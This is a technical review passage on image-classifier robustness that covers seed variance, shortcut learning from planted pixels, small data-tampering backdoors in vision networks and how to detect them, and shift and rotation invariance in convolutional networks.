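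Making the network wider does not change the typical size of the random part, as the estimate for untouched weights showed, but averaging the scores of several networks trained from different seeds reduces it. With ten networks, the typical shift falls from 0.12 to about 0.04, while the average margin stays about the same. Averaging does not remove a reaction that all ten have learned, such as mistaking a dot for the end of a stroke.

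These are calculations, and a sweep with each setting switched on and off would be needed to confirm them.

### Six digit networks under impulse noise

*MNIST-C* (2019), a collection of corrupted MNIST test sets, includes results for six quite different digit classifiers, all between 98.4% and 99.4% accurate on clean images. Under impulse noise, a plain convolutional network classified 95.2% of the digits correctly, a capsule network 85.5%, and three networks with defences against adversarial changes between 50% and 57%. Under a milder kind of noise, all six stayed between 97% and 99%, so neither the clean scores nor the milder test would have revealed the large differences under impulse noise.

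The best of the six under impulse noise, with 97.1%, was the classifier that Schott and colleagues designed. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like, searches each model for the image $G_k$ closest to the input $x$, and scores digit $k$ mainly by

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert G_k - x \rVert^2 .$$

If all ten models produce black at some rim pixel, turning that pixel white lowers every score by the same $1/(2\sigma^2)$, so the margin doesn't change. The cancellation is exact only where all the models are black. A white pixel near the digit can fit one model better than another. The classifier also adds a small constant to each class before computing probabilities, so an image that fits none of the models gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten digits. An ordinary softmax doesn't guarantee this lower confidence on strange images.

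### The same design with another seed

Networks can also differ when only the random seed has changed. Networks with similar scores on ordinary data can behave quite differently on other data, which *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calls underspecification.

The clearest recent example is *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which compares six speech recognition networks of the same design, trained with different random seeds. The networks' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. A network's rank on the familiar recordings didn't predict its rank on the others.

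For images, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, which counts an image only if a computer can prove that no small change alters the answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. An earlier study of 50 ImageNet networks found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in ordinary accuracy. Part of the spread in robustness may come from the proof method, which can fail even when no damaging change exists. Still, the spread is wide enough to make the seed a plausible cause of the twofold gap between Nam and Kil's networks.

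### Predicting failures from ordinary images

If test accuracy doesn't separate robust networks from fragile ones, some other measurement on ordinary images might. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for one in the values that a network computes just before its last layer. For each image these values form a vector, and the vectors of all images in one class form a cloud of points. One simple measure of the cloud's dimension is the participation ratio,

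$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the cloud's $i$-th main direction. If five directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 5. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1. The study's main measure, the effective dimension, is similar but gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

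They trained several convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, with 48 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and seed for each design and training rule. All the networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly and 88% to 95% of the test images. They then froze each network, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and measured the network's accuracy on those classes.

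Networks with a smaller effective dimension on CIFAR-10 were less accurate on the new classes. The correlation between dimension and accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 in the five designs shown on Chou and colleagues' poster. One sentence on the poster reverses this relation, but all the plotted correlations are positive. Their explanation is that a small dimension indicates that a network relies on few features, which are useful for the training classes but for little else. A large dimension alone doesn't show that a network will do well, since untrained networks have one too.

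The measure also worked on pretrained ImageNet networks, where PyTorch offers two sets of weights for the same design, an older set and a newer, more accurate one. For one design, the newer weights were 2.6 percentage points better on ImageNet but 13.5 points worse on photographs of cars. Effective dimension and a related measure correctly predicted which set would do better on other datasets in 73% of comparisons, while ImageNet accuracy did so in 37%. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a link in the same direction across 52 ImageNet networks, but between effective dimension and ordinary accuracy.

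Effective dimension is a poor basis for choosing a network that tolerates a white pixel. The new classes in these tests required a new last layer, whereas a changed pixel leaves the digit in its old class. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on the same ten classes with noise, fog and other corruptions, the link with dimension did not hold. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor there, though not a reliable one.

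## Hiding the label in one pixel to see what the network learns

The next test changes the training images, whereas the tests so far change an image only after training. You add one white pixel to every training digit at a position that identifies its class, such as row 4 of the left border for every "0" and row 6 for every "1". You train a network on these images and then test it on digits without the added pixel. If the network has learned the shapes of the digits, its accuracy should stay near 99%, but if it has learned only the pixel, it can do no better than guess.

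The added pixel is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Shortcuts also occur naturally. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cows, which mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can learn to answer "cow" for any large green area. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a widely used survey, covers such cases in vision, language and other fields. If you plant the shortcut yourself, you know exactly what it is and can remove it.

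### Digits with a coded border pixel

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran this test on MNIST and called the altered dataset binary shiftMNIST. They trained a ResNet and an invertible network (described below) with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. They also trained the invertible network with an extra loss of their own.

| Network and loss | Error on training images | Error on test digits without the pixel |
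|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 0.00% | 73.80% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 0.00% | 57.09% |
| Invertible network, extra loss | 0.02% | 34.73% |

On ordinary MNIST, the invertible network has a test error of 0.39%. Adding one pixel to each training image raised this to 57%, although the digits were as legible as before. Guessing would give an error of 90%, so both networks had learned something about shape, but far less than they could have from these images.

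The extra loss lowered the error of the invertible network by 22.4 percentage points. The gap to the ResNet is larger, at 39.1 points, but part of that comes from the different design. (The "difference" of 38.33 that Jacobsen and colleagues print matches neither comparison.)

In a second dataset, textured shiftMNIST, the background texture reveals the class in the training images. The same three networks had higher errors on this dataset, at 87.8%, 73.7% and 60.0%. These figures aren't comparable with those for the pixel, because the texture fills the whole background and the test pairs textures with digits at random. The texture is therefore still present in the test but misleading, whereas the pixel was missing.

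### Why training stops at the pixel

As in the two-class network discussed earlier, weight updates shrink once the network is confident. With ten classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score $s_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - [k = y],$$

where the bracket is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. At the start of training, each digit has a probability of about 0.1, so the error signal for the right class is about 0.9 in size. Suppose the network then learns to use the pixel, and this puts the right class 7 points ahead of each of the other nine. The right class now has a probability of 99.2%, and the error signal has shrunk to 0.008. Every weight update contains this signal as a factor, including the updates to weights that could detect loops and strokes. These weights now learn about a hundred times more slowly, although nothing is wrong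 with the features they detect.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes the same process for photographs with natural shortcuts. Once the shortcut fits most of the training images, the loss on them flattens out. The network then tends to memorise the few images that the shortcut gets wrong, instead of learning the feature that defines the class.

This explains why training stops, but not why the network learns the pixel first. In a fully connected network, the updates for a border pixel that lights up for only one class all push in the same direction, while those for a pixel in the middle of the frame partly cancel because it lights up for many digits. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar earlier result for a one-layer network, in which the gradients for a simple feature grow steadily while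 those for a complex one fluctuate. But digit shapes are also fairly easy to learn, and the networks probably learn something about them before the error signal fades. That would account for the 26% and 43% of digits that the two networks still classified correctly without the pixel.

### A loss that penalises leftover information

The invertible network turns the 784 pixel values into 784 other numbers, from which one can recover the image exactly. Ten of these numbers are the class scores, and the other 774 don't affect the network's answer.

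Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the unused numbers of a network that had been trained normally on ordinary MNIST. This classifier had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own scores, so the unused numbers contained enough information to recognise the digit. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise this, because it measures only how well the ten scores predict the label.

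Their extra loss does discourage it. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the ten scores give to the right digit, and $q_y$ the probability that a second network gives it after seeing only the other 774 numbers. The main network has weights $\theta$ and the second has weights $\phi$. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \left( -\log p_y + \log q_y \right)$$

on average over the images. The second network tries to raise $q_y$, that is, to read the digit from the unused numbers. The main network tries to lower $q_y$ while keeping $p_y$ high. It can't simply throw information away, because it is invertible. If the second network can read the digit's shape from the unused numbers, the main network has to move that information into the ten scores, even when the pixel alone already predicts the label. (A further term keeps training stable and makes the scores and the unused numbers more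 independent of each other.)

Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the unused numbers contain no information about the label in training, and certain other conditions hold, then the ten scores contain all the label information left in the images once the pixel is gone. One of those conditions is that removing the pixel doesn't make the unused numbers more informative about the label.

That condition can fail in shiftMNIST, because the shape and the pixel always agree in training. A network could use the pixel for its scores and store only the disagreement between shape and pixel in the unused numbers. The disagreement is always zero in training, so the second network can learn nothing from it. When the pixel is removed, the disagreement reveals the shape, but the network doesn't use those numbers for its answer. This may be one reason an error of 34.7% remained. Another possible reason is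 that the extra loss doesn't fully achieve its goal. After a network was trained with it on ordinary MNIST, a classifier trained on the unused numbers still had an error of only 27.7%.

### One pixel in a photograph

The planted pixel is unusually easy to find when the images are digits on a black background. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) made it harder to find in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each, drawing its position and colour at random from a distribution centred on different values for each class. The pixel therefore moved slightly from image to image. They then trained two convolutional networks, a VGG-16 and a 101-layer ResNet, that were already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

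Both networks were almost perfectly accurate when the test images contained the pixel for their class. Without it, accuracy fell nearly to the 10% expected from guessing, though the ResNet did somewhat better than the VGG. When the test images contained the pixel for another class, accuracy was at or below 10%. Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation made no real difference.

In a follow-up experiment, Malhotra and colleagues first trained the VGG on clean photographs, where it reached nearly 90% accuracy, and then continued its training on photographs with the pixel. Afterwards, its accuracy on clean photographs was close to 10%, and it misclassified every photograph that had another class's pixel. The network had lost its ability to recognise the objects, even though they were still in every training image.

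Wu and colleagues planted pixels for a practical purpose. They wanted to let people publish photographs that are useless for training a network. For each class they tried every position with the eight extreme colours and chose the combination with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{average change to the images of the class}}{\text{variance of that change}} .$$

This favours a pixel that stands out strongly and equally in every image. (On MNIST, any never-lit pixel would be ideal, because turning it white changes every image by exactly the same amount.) A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs classified 15.6% of the clean test photographs correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training. Accuracy fell from 87% and 89% to about 18% for two small vision transformers. Across six versions of a ResNet with 0.37 million to 146 million weights, accuracy ranged from 15% to 22%,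 with no clear trend by size.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of pixel. When Wu and colleagues gave each class a random position and colour instead, the ResNet-18 averaged 50.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points over ten runs. Accuracy was 46.2% with a well-chosen position and random colours, and 85.3% with a fixed colour at varying positions. The 15.6% figure therefore describes a shortcut designed to be as easy as possible. A pixel that revealed the class by accident would probably do less harm.

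How well the network resists the shortcut also depends on the training rule. The table gives the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test photographs:

| Training rule | Trained on clean photographs | Trained with the planted pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| Blanking out a random square (Cutout) | 94.8% | 61.7% |
| Cutout and random distortions (RandAugment) | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity up to 8/255 | 82.7% | 11.1% |
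| Adversarial training, L2 up to 0.5 | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial training, L2 up to 1 | 82.6% | 50.3% |
| Adversarial training, L2 up to 2 | 73.5% | 73.7% |

Adversarial training means training on images altered to make the current network fail, and its effect here depends on how one measures the size of a change. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows only a faint change at each pixel, so the planted pixel always remains a perfect clue. In L2, recolouring one pixel is a change of at most $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, since each of the three colour values can change by at most 1. A limit of 2 is therefore enough to erase the planted pixel or replace it with that of another class. At that limit the shortcut did no harm, but accuracy on clean photographs was much lower. Cutout helps with less loss of accuracy because the square sometimes covers the pixel, and the network then has to use the rest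 of the picture.

### Altering one class, or giving it a false label

Someone who wants to sabotage a network might alter the training images of just one class. Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Are You Tampering With My Data?* They chose one pixel position at random and set its blue value to 0 in every training image of one class, such as airplanes. They then made the same change to the test images of another class. This alters an image even less than a white dot does, because red and green stay the same and some images have little blue at that position anyway.

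They tried six networks on CIFAR-10. Four of them misclassified between 74% and 90% of the altered test images, compared with 5% to 29% after normal training. For the remaining two, a DenseNet and a ResNet-18, the figures were 61% and 42%. Results were similar on photographs of house numbers, where the same four networks misclassified at least 89%. The ResNet-18 was an unusual case, since it expected much larger images and already misclassified 24% of the CIFAR-10 class without any tampering. (A magazine report by Schlegel, in *A single pixel to fool an algorithm*, gives the classes as dogs and ships, and says that five of the six networks took more than 70% of the ships for dogs.)

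In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) drew an x-shape of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of half the zeros in the MNIST training set and relabelled those zeros as "1". The trained network was close to perfect on clean digits, but it misclassified every zero with the x-shape as a "1". The same happened when they put a c-shape in the top right corner of half the eights and labelled them "9".

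This network had learned the digit shapes as well as the patch, because the patch carried no information about the other digits and the network still had to recognize zeros without it. A test on clean images would therefore not reveal the problem, whereas the same test exposes it at once in the shiftMNIST experiment.

Borji and Lin found a way to locate the patch without knowing about it beforehand. They fed the network a million images of random noise, sorted them by the network's answer, and averaged the images in each group. If brightening a pixel makes the network more likely to answer "1", that pixel is brighter on average in the images classified as "1". The corner with the patch stood out in these averages, while the average gradient of the loss showed it only faintly. Noise is useful here because it includes bright pixels in the corners, where real digits never have any.

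### Is the pixel a legitimate feature?

These networks arguably did nothing wrong. In the shiftMNIST training set, sorting the images by digit shape or by border pixel gives the same classes, and nothing in the data indicates that the labels are meant to refer to shape. Someone who had never seen writing might also conclude that the pixel determines the label and the shape is irrelevant.

The objection is strong against tests that move the pixel. When a "3" carries the pixel of a "7", the two clues conflict, and the training images give no basis for choosing between them. The objection also applies to an experiment in which Malhotra and colleagues planted the pixel in only three of the ten classes. Accuracy on those three was almost 100% with the pixel but below chance without it, while accuracy on the seven unaltered classes stayed near 90%. But every training image of the three classes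 had the pixel, so a missing pixel was perfect evidence for one of the other seven. Even an ideal learner could have assigned an image without the pixel to one of those seven classes.

It is weaker when every class has a pixel and the test removes those pixels. A missing pixel then favours no class, and the shape still indicates the right one. A network that had learned both clues would fit the training data just as well and still work without the pixel. The test shows that ordinary training doesn't produce this more useful solution, even though the data allows it.

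People also tend to learn just one clue, but theirs is usually shape. In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), volunteers learned to sort unfamiliar images in which several features predicted the category. They mostly relied on a single feature, usually shape, even when another feature was a better predictor. Some of them therefore chose a less predictive feature than a network would have. They had this preference before they saw the images, and it suits a world in which shape nearly always matters. A network that starts from random weights has no such preference, and the networks pretrained on ImageNet didn't have it to a useful degree either.

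### A pixel that is right most of the time

Shortcuts in natural data are rarely perfect, so it matters what the network learns when the pixel is less reliable. The pixel can be missing from some images or indicate the wrong class.

Malhotra and colleagues tested the VGG on photographs without the pixel. When 90% of the training photographs had the pixel, accuracy on this test was about 70%, compared with about 90% after normal training. Accuracy rose as they added the pixel to fewer training images, but it hadn't fully recovered when 70% of them had one. The network may simply have had too few useful images, rather than preferring the pixel even when it was unreliable. With the pixel in 90% of the 50,000 training images, only 5,000 images give the network much reason to learn about shape. A network trained on those 5,000 alone would also do worse than one trained on 50,000 images without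 the pixel. Comparing the network trained on the 5,000 with the one trained on the mixed set would show whether the pixel does any harm beyond making the other 45,000 images useless.

They also found that an L2 penalty on the weights made the network worse on clean photographs. This is surprising, because in a linear classifier such a penalty should favour the shape. A lead of 7 from one white pixel requires a weight of 7, whose square is 49. The same lead spread over 150 lit pixels requires weights of 0.047, whose squares add up to 0.33. In a deep network, many layers can each amplify the pixel a little, which may remove most of the extra penalty.

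Suppose the pixel indicates the correct digit in 90% of the images and a random one of the nine wrong digits in the rest. The pixel is then $0.9 / (0.1/9) = 81$ times as likely to indicate a given digit when that digit is the true one as when another digit is. If the pixel's mistakes are unrelated to the handwriting, an ideal classifier should add $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$ to the score of the digit the pixel indicates. It should therefore keep the class of a clearly written digit with a margin above 4.4 whatever the pixel indicates, but follow the pixel when the margin is 2.7.

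Whether a real network learns to weigh the clues this way may depend on the number of training images. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images that they already have. You can first send a rule for predicting the labels and then the corrections. For a rule $p$, the total length of the message in bits is

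$$L(p) + N \cdot (\text{average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained}).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the rule. A simple rule is short but leaves more to correct. Marty and colleagues propose that networks behave roughly as if they chose the rule with the shortest total message. With few images, that is the simple rule. With many images, a longer rule can shorten the corrections by more than it adds in length.

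The rule "follow the pixel" leaves about 0.79 bits of corrections per label when the pixel is right 90% of the time. A rule based on shape that is right for 99% of the digits, with mistakes also spread evenly, leaves about 0.11. With 60,000 images, the shape rule saves about 40,000 bits in corrections, so it gives a shorter total description if the rule itself takes fewer than 40,000 extra bits to describe. With 6,000 images, the saving is only 4,000 bits. If the pixel is always right, following it leaves nothing to correct, so the shape rule can't give a shorter total however many images there are. More training data of the same kind would therefore not have helped the networks trained on shiftMNIST.

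More training data can even do harm. Marty and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which a network has to tell whether a digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour is an easy but unreliable clue. The rightmost column of pixels contains one of many random patterns, each of which reveals something about the image's source and hence about its label, but the network has to memorise the patterns to use them. The theory predicts that as the number of images grows, a network will rely first on colour, then on shape, and eventually on the patterns as well. Networks followed this order in the experiment. There is thus a range of dataset sizes in which the network relies on shape, which defines the class. Above that range, memorising the patterns becomes worthwhile.

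### What makes a feature simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn easy features first. In a well-known demonstration, Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one, always pairing a handwritten "0" with a car and a "1" with a truck. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained based its answer entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle didn't change the answer, and using larger networks, adversarial training or averaging several networks didn't change this reliance on the digit. The 2026 study repeated the task and kept only the strongest components of the trained networks' weights. Those components did respond to the vehicle. Some of what a network learns about the harder feature may therefore exist in its weights without affecting the answer, much as the invertible network kept the digit's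 shape in numbers it didn't use.

The meaning of "simple" is less clear. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, networks that had to recognise textures relied on a few low-frequency components, which are the broad, gradual changes in brightness across an image, even though fine detail would have predicted the class better. But a single planted pixel contains all frequencies in equal measure, so a preference for low ones can't explain why networks learn it so readily. The pixel is simple in other ways, because a weighted sum is enough to detect it and a rule based on it is short.

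Because the planted pixel is such a small detail, Malhotra and colleagues tried to filter it out. They replaced the first layer of a VGG network with 64 fixed filters that respond to stripes of a certain width and direction, like cells in the visual cortex. With filters tuned to stripes 4 or 5 pixels apart, the network was about equally accurate with and without the planted pixel. But its accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images fell from about 95% to about 70%, partly because the filters worked on grey-scale images. They also point out that a larger planted feature would pass through the filters, and the network would probably rely on that instead.

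Explanations for the preference differ too. The gradient argument above attributes it to training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that networks tend towards simple functions even before training, and *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that traces this tendency to activation functions such as ReLU. A result from Wu and colleagues fits both accounts. When their ResNet-18 first reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less from their starting values on images with the planted pixel than on clean ones. The shortcut was close to the starting weights, and once the network had learned it, there was little training error left to move the weights further.

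### Learning the whole image

Another way to keep a network from learning only the shortcut is to train it on a task that requires more than the shortcut. Li and colleagues trained networks to model what the images of each class look like, then classified each new image by choosing the class whose model fit it best. A network that models all the pixels in a "3" still has to learn the strokes after it gets the border pixel right.

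They compared this with ordinary training on five datasets with natural shortcuts. One dataset shows land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, the model-based classifier was 79.4% accurate and the ordinary one was 32.2% accurate. The model-based classifier also did better on the other four datasets, by 8 to 19 percentage points. But on test data similar to the training data, it was less accurate on two of the five. On one of those, a collection of online comments, its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier.

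The digit classifier of Schott and colleagues scores each digit by squared distance, so we can roughly predict how it would respond to the planted pixel. Suppose each of its ten models has learned its own border pixel. If the pixel is missing, all ten scores drop equally and the classification depends on the digit's shape. A pixel from another class gives that class an advantage of 2 in squared distance. Sliding a "1" sideways by one pixel changes the squared distance by about 21, so the shape should usually still determine the answer. A model that also learned how reliable each pixel is would give the border pixel far more weight, since it never varies within a class. It would still recognise digits without the pixel, but a pixel in the wrong place could easily mislead it.

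## Moving, turning and corrupting the digit

Moving a "1" sideways by one pixel changes pixels all along the edges of the stroke. This is a much larger change in L2 distance than turning one pixel white, though a person barely notices it. Such shifts are common because scanners, cameras and cropping programs rarely place two pictures in exactly the same position.

A first-layer unit of a fully connected network computes the sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$. When the digit moves one pixel to the right, each brightness $x_i$ meets the weight of the next pixel instead, so the sum changes by

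$$\sum_i (w_{i+1} - w_i)\, x_i .$$

This change is small if neighbouring weights are similar, but nothing in the design makes them similar. If you scrambled the 784 pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, a fully connected network would learn the scrambled digits just as well. After scrambling, moving the original digit by one pixel becomes an arbitrary rearrangement of pixels. The design treats both datasets alike, so it has no built-in tolerance for such moves. The network could still learn to ignore them from examples of shifted digits, but MNIST contains few because all its digits are centred in the same way.

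### Keeping every second value

Convolutional networks look as if they should cope better, because they apply the same filters everywhere. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, separates two properties that people often confuse. A function $F$ is shift-equivariant if moving the input moves the output by the same amount, and shift-invariant if moving the input leaves the output as it was:

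$$F(\text{shift}(x)) = \text{shift}(F(x)), \qquad F(\text{shift}(x)) = F(x).$$

Convolution is equivariant, so shifting the input shifts the feature maps. Averaging each feature map over all positions provides the invariance a classifier should have, because an average doesn't depend on where the values are. Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and a final average would give the same answer wherever a pattern appeared (edge effects aside), even for patterns unlike anything in the training set.

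Most networks also downsample, which means that they keep only every second value of a feature map to save computation. Max pooling does this too. It amounts to taking the maximum at every position and then dropping half the results in each direction. Zhang shows the effect on a row of eight values, where the last value has the first as its neighbour:

| Step | Original | Moved by one |
|---|---|---|
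| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Maximum of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

The maxima still move with the input. But dropping every second maximum breaks this correspondence, and the average doubles even though the pattern is the same. This distortion is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. It appears when a signal contains finer detail than the remaining samples can represent.

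Each downsampling step doubles the spacing between the remaining values. After two steps, a digit network's feature maps are guaranteed to shift with the digit only when it moves by a multiple of four pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is 1 in 16 of all whole-pixel moves. Azulay and Weiss put the spacing at 60 pixels for InceptionResNetV2, a large network for photographs, and so expect exact invariance for 1 move in 3,600. Many digit networks also end in fully connected layers, which would break the invariance even without aliasing.

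### One-pixel moves in photographs

To find out how often this matters, Azulay and Weiss tested ready-made ImageNet networks from two programming libraries on 1,000 photographs. In one test, they cut a square out of each photograph and moved the square by one pixel. The top answer changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs, depending on the network. In another test, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed the top answer for 11% to 29%. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from this kind of test. They tried only one move per photograph and did not search for one that would change the answer.

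The networks were trained on randomly placed crops, so a photograph and the same photograph shifted by one pixel were equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue that such training produces invariance only for pictures that resemble the training pictures, because the loss doesn't reward invariance for any others. ImageNet's pictures are also quite uniform. For example, nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face.

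As evidence, they found that failures became rarer when the shrunken photograph was closer to the network's usual input size. At about 220 pixels, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% at 100 pixels for the more modern networks. They also scored each ordinary crop by its similarity to its ten nearest training pictures. The answer almost never changed for the most similar crops, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar.

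Atypical pictures may simply have smaller margins, so any change would flip their classification more easily. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in a picture also predicts how other networks react to a move, but apparently less well than the picture's similarity to the training pictures does. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a network is usually more confident about familiar pictures.

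### Blurring, or choosing which values to keep

The most direct fix is to stop downsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without it on CIFAR-10. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, at around 80%, and moving a picture on a black background never changed its classification, even at picture sizes not used in training. This approach is practical for small images, including MNIST digits, which are smaller than CIFAR-10 images, but it requires too much computation for large photographs.

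Zhang instead blurs the values before dropping half of them. In the example, the blur replaces each maximum with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Dropping half of the results leaves 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original and four values of 0.75 for the moved version. Both now average 0.75.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained without shifted pictures gave the same answer to two differently shifted copies of a picture 88.1% of the time, and adding a five-value blur raised this to 96.3%. On ImageNet, the gain for a 50-layer ResNet was only 2.1 percentage points, but this was still more than the 0.6 points gained by doubling the number of layers. The blur also raised accuracy by almost a point, although Zhang had reason to expect a drop because blurring removes information.

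Blurring only partly fixes the problem because ReLUs follow it. Suppose the next unit subtracts 0.8 from each value and applies ReLU. The original then gives 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and the moved version gives four zeros, so the averages differ again. (Azulay and Weiss print a similar example in which one value should be 1 instead of 6, but the error doesn't affect their conclusion.) When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs with a black background, a one-pixel move still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

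*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) avoids the ReLU problem with a method called adaptive polyphase sampling. In the example, downsampling can keep the values at either the odd or the even positions, and this method keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares. That set is 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the move. Because the values are identical, not just similar, a later ReLU gives the same output for both. An image has four such sets to choose from at each downsampling step.

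The ImageNet test used an 18-layer ResNet and circular moves, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. Consistency was 80.4% for the ordinary network, at most 87.9% with blurring and 100% with adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling also raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. It no longer guarantees full consistency with ordinary crops, where new pixels enter at the edge. With these crops on CIFAR-10, it raised consistency from 90.8% to 95.1%, the same as the strongest blur.

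Digits are an easier case because their background is black. A circular move and an ordinary one produce the same image as long as no part of the digit leaves the frame. A digit network with adaptive sampling, a final average and filters that wrap around the edges should therefore give exactly the same answer after any such move, unless there is a tie between the sets.

A consistent answer may still be wrong. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, which none of their networks had seen in training. The network with adaptive sampling remained 100% consistent, while one trained on moved pictures dropped to 84.9%, but both classified only about 45% of the pictures correctly. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), a follow-up in which the network learns which set to keep, gives the extreme example of a network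 that always outputs zeros, which is perfectly shift-invariant.

### Turning a digit by up to 30 degrees

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, moved MNIST digits by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically and turned them by up to 30 degrees. They used five horizontal positions, five vertical positions and 31 angles, so they could try all 775 combinations on every digit. They tested an ordinary convolutional network that ends with an averaging step, and another trained adversarially against small changes to every pixel. The first network classified 99.3% of the unchanged digits correctly, and the second 98.7%.

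| Change | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, worst | Adversarially trained, random | Adversarially trained, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 98.6% | 89.8% | 93.7% | 34.1% |
| Turn | 95.7% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 72.0% |
| Both | 94.2% | 26.0% | 88.0% | 1.2% |

The ordinary network classified most randomly moved and turned digits correctly, but about three quarters of the digits had at least one combination of move and turn that made it fail. If moves and turns caused failures independently, roughly 64% of the digits would have no such combination. Only 26% had none, partly because the combined test includes 775 changes per digit instead of 25 or 31. A few badly written digits probably become ambiguous when tilted, but surely too few to explain the drop. Adding randomly moved and turned digits to the training images raised the share of digits with no failures from 26% to 95.8%.

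Adversarial training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts in the digit's position. The training covered only changes of limited size at each pixel, and moving the digit by even one pixel can change the pixels along the whole edge of a stroke by more than that limit. This may explain why the training didn't protect against shifts, but it doesn't explain why the training made the network more vulnerable to them.

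The search method affects the measured accuracy here as well. The ordinary network kept 79.8% accuracy against a search that followed the gradient, but only 73.3% against ten random combinations of shift and rotation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against position and angle and found large flat regions on MNIST, where the gradient doesn't show which way to search. Because only the two shifts and the angle vary, an exhaustive search is feasible, and it is far more reliable.

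### Learning that position doesn't matter

Moves of three pixels are small compared with those in Biscione and Bowers (2021), *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*. They enlarged digits and other small pictures to 50 by 50 pixels and put them at the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels wide. They trained seven convolutional networks on pictures in this one place, then tested the networks on the same pictures all over the canvas, so any loss of accuracy was due to position alone.

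The accuracy of AlexNet and a plain VGG16 fell to chance when the images were moved. Of the seven networks, only DenseNet-121 recognised images from most of the datasets at new positions without pretraining, and nobody knows quite why. Global average pooling let two versions of VGG16 reach 98% accuracy across the canvas, but a ResNet-50, which has this pooling by design, did poorly. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, as expected from downsampling.

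Earlier training on pictures in many positions helped a great deal. One VGG16 was trained first on handwritten letters all over the canvas and then on digits only at the left edge. It correctly classified 96.8% of digits placed across the canvas.

Each letter had to appear all over the canvas, though. When Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each, the network recognised each letter only in its own area, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas. It also didn't recognise digits away from their training position.

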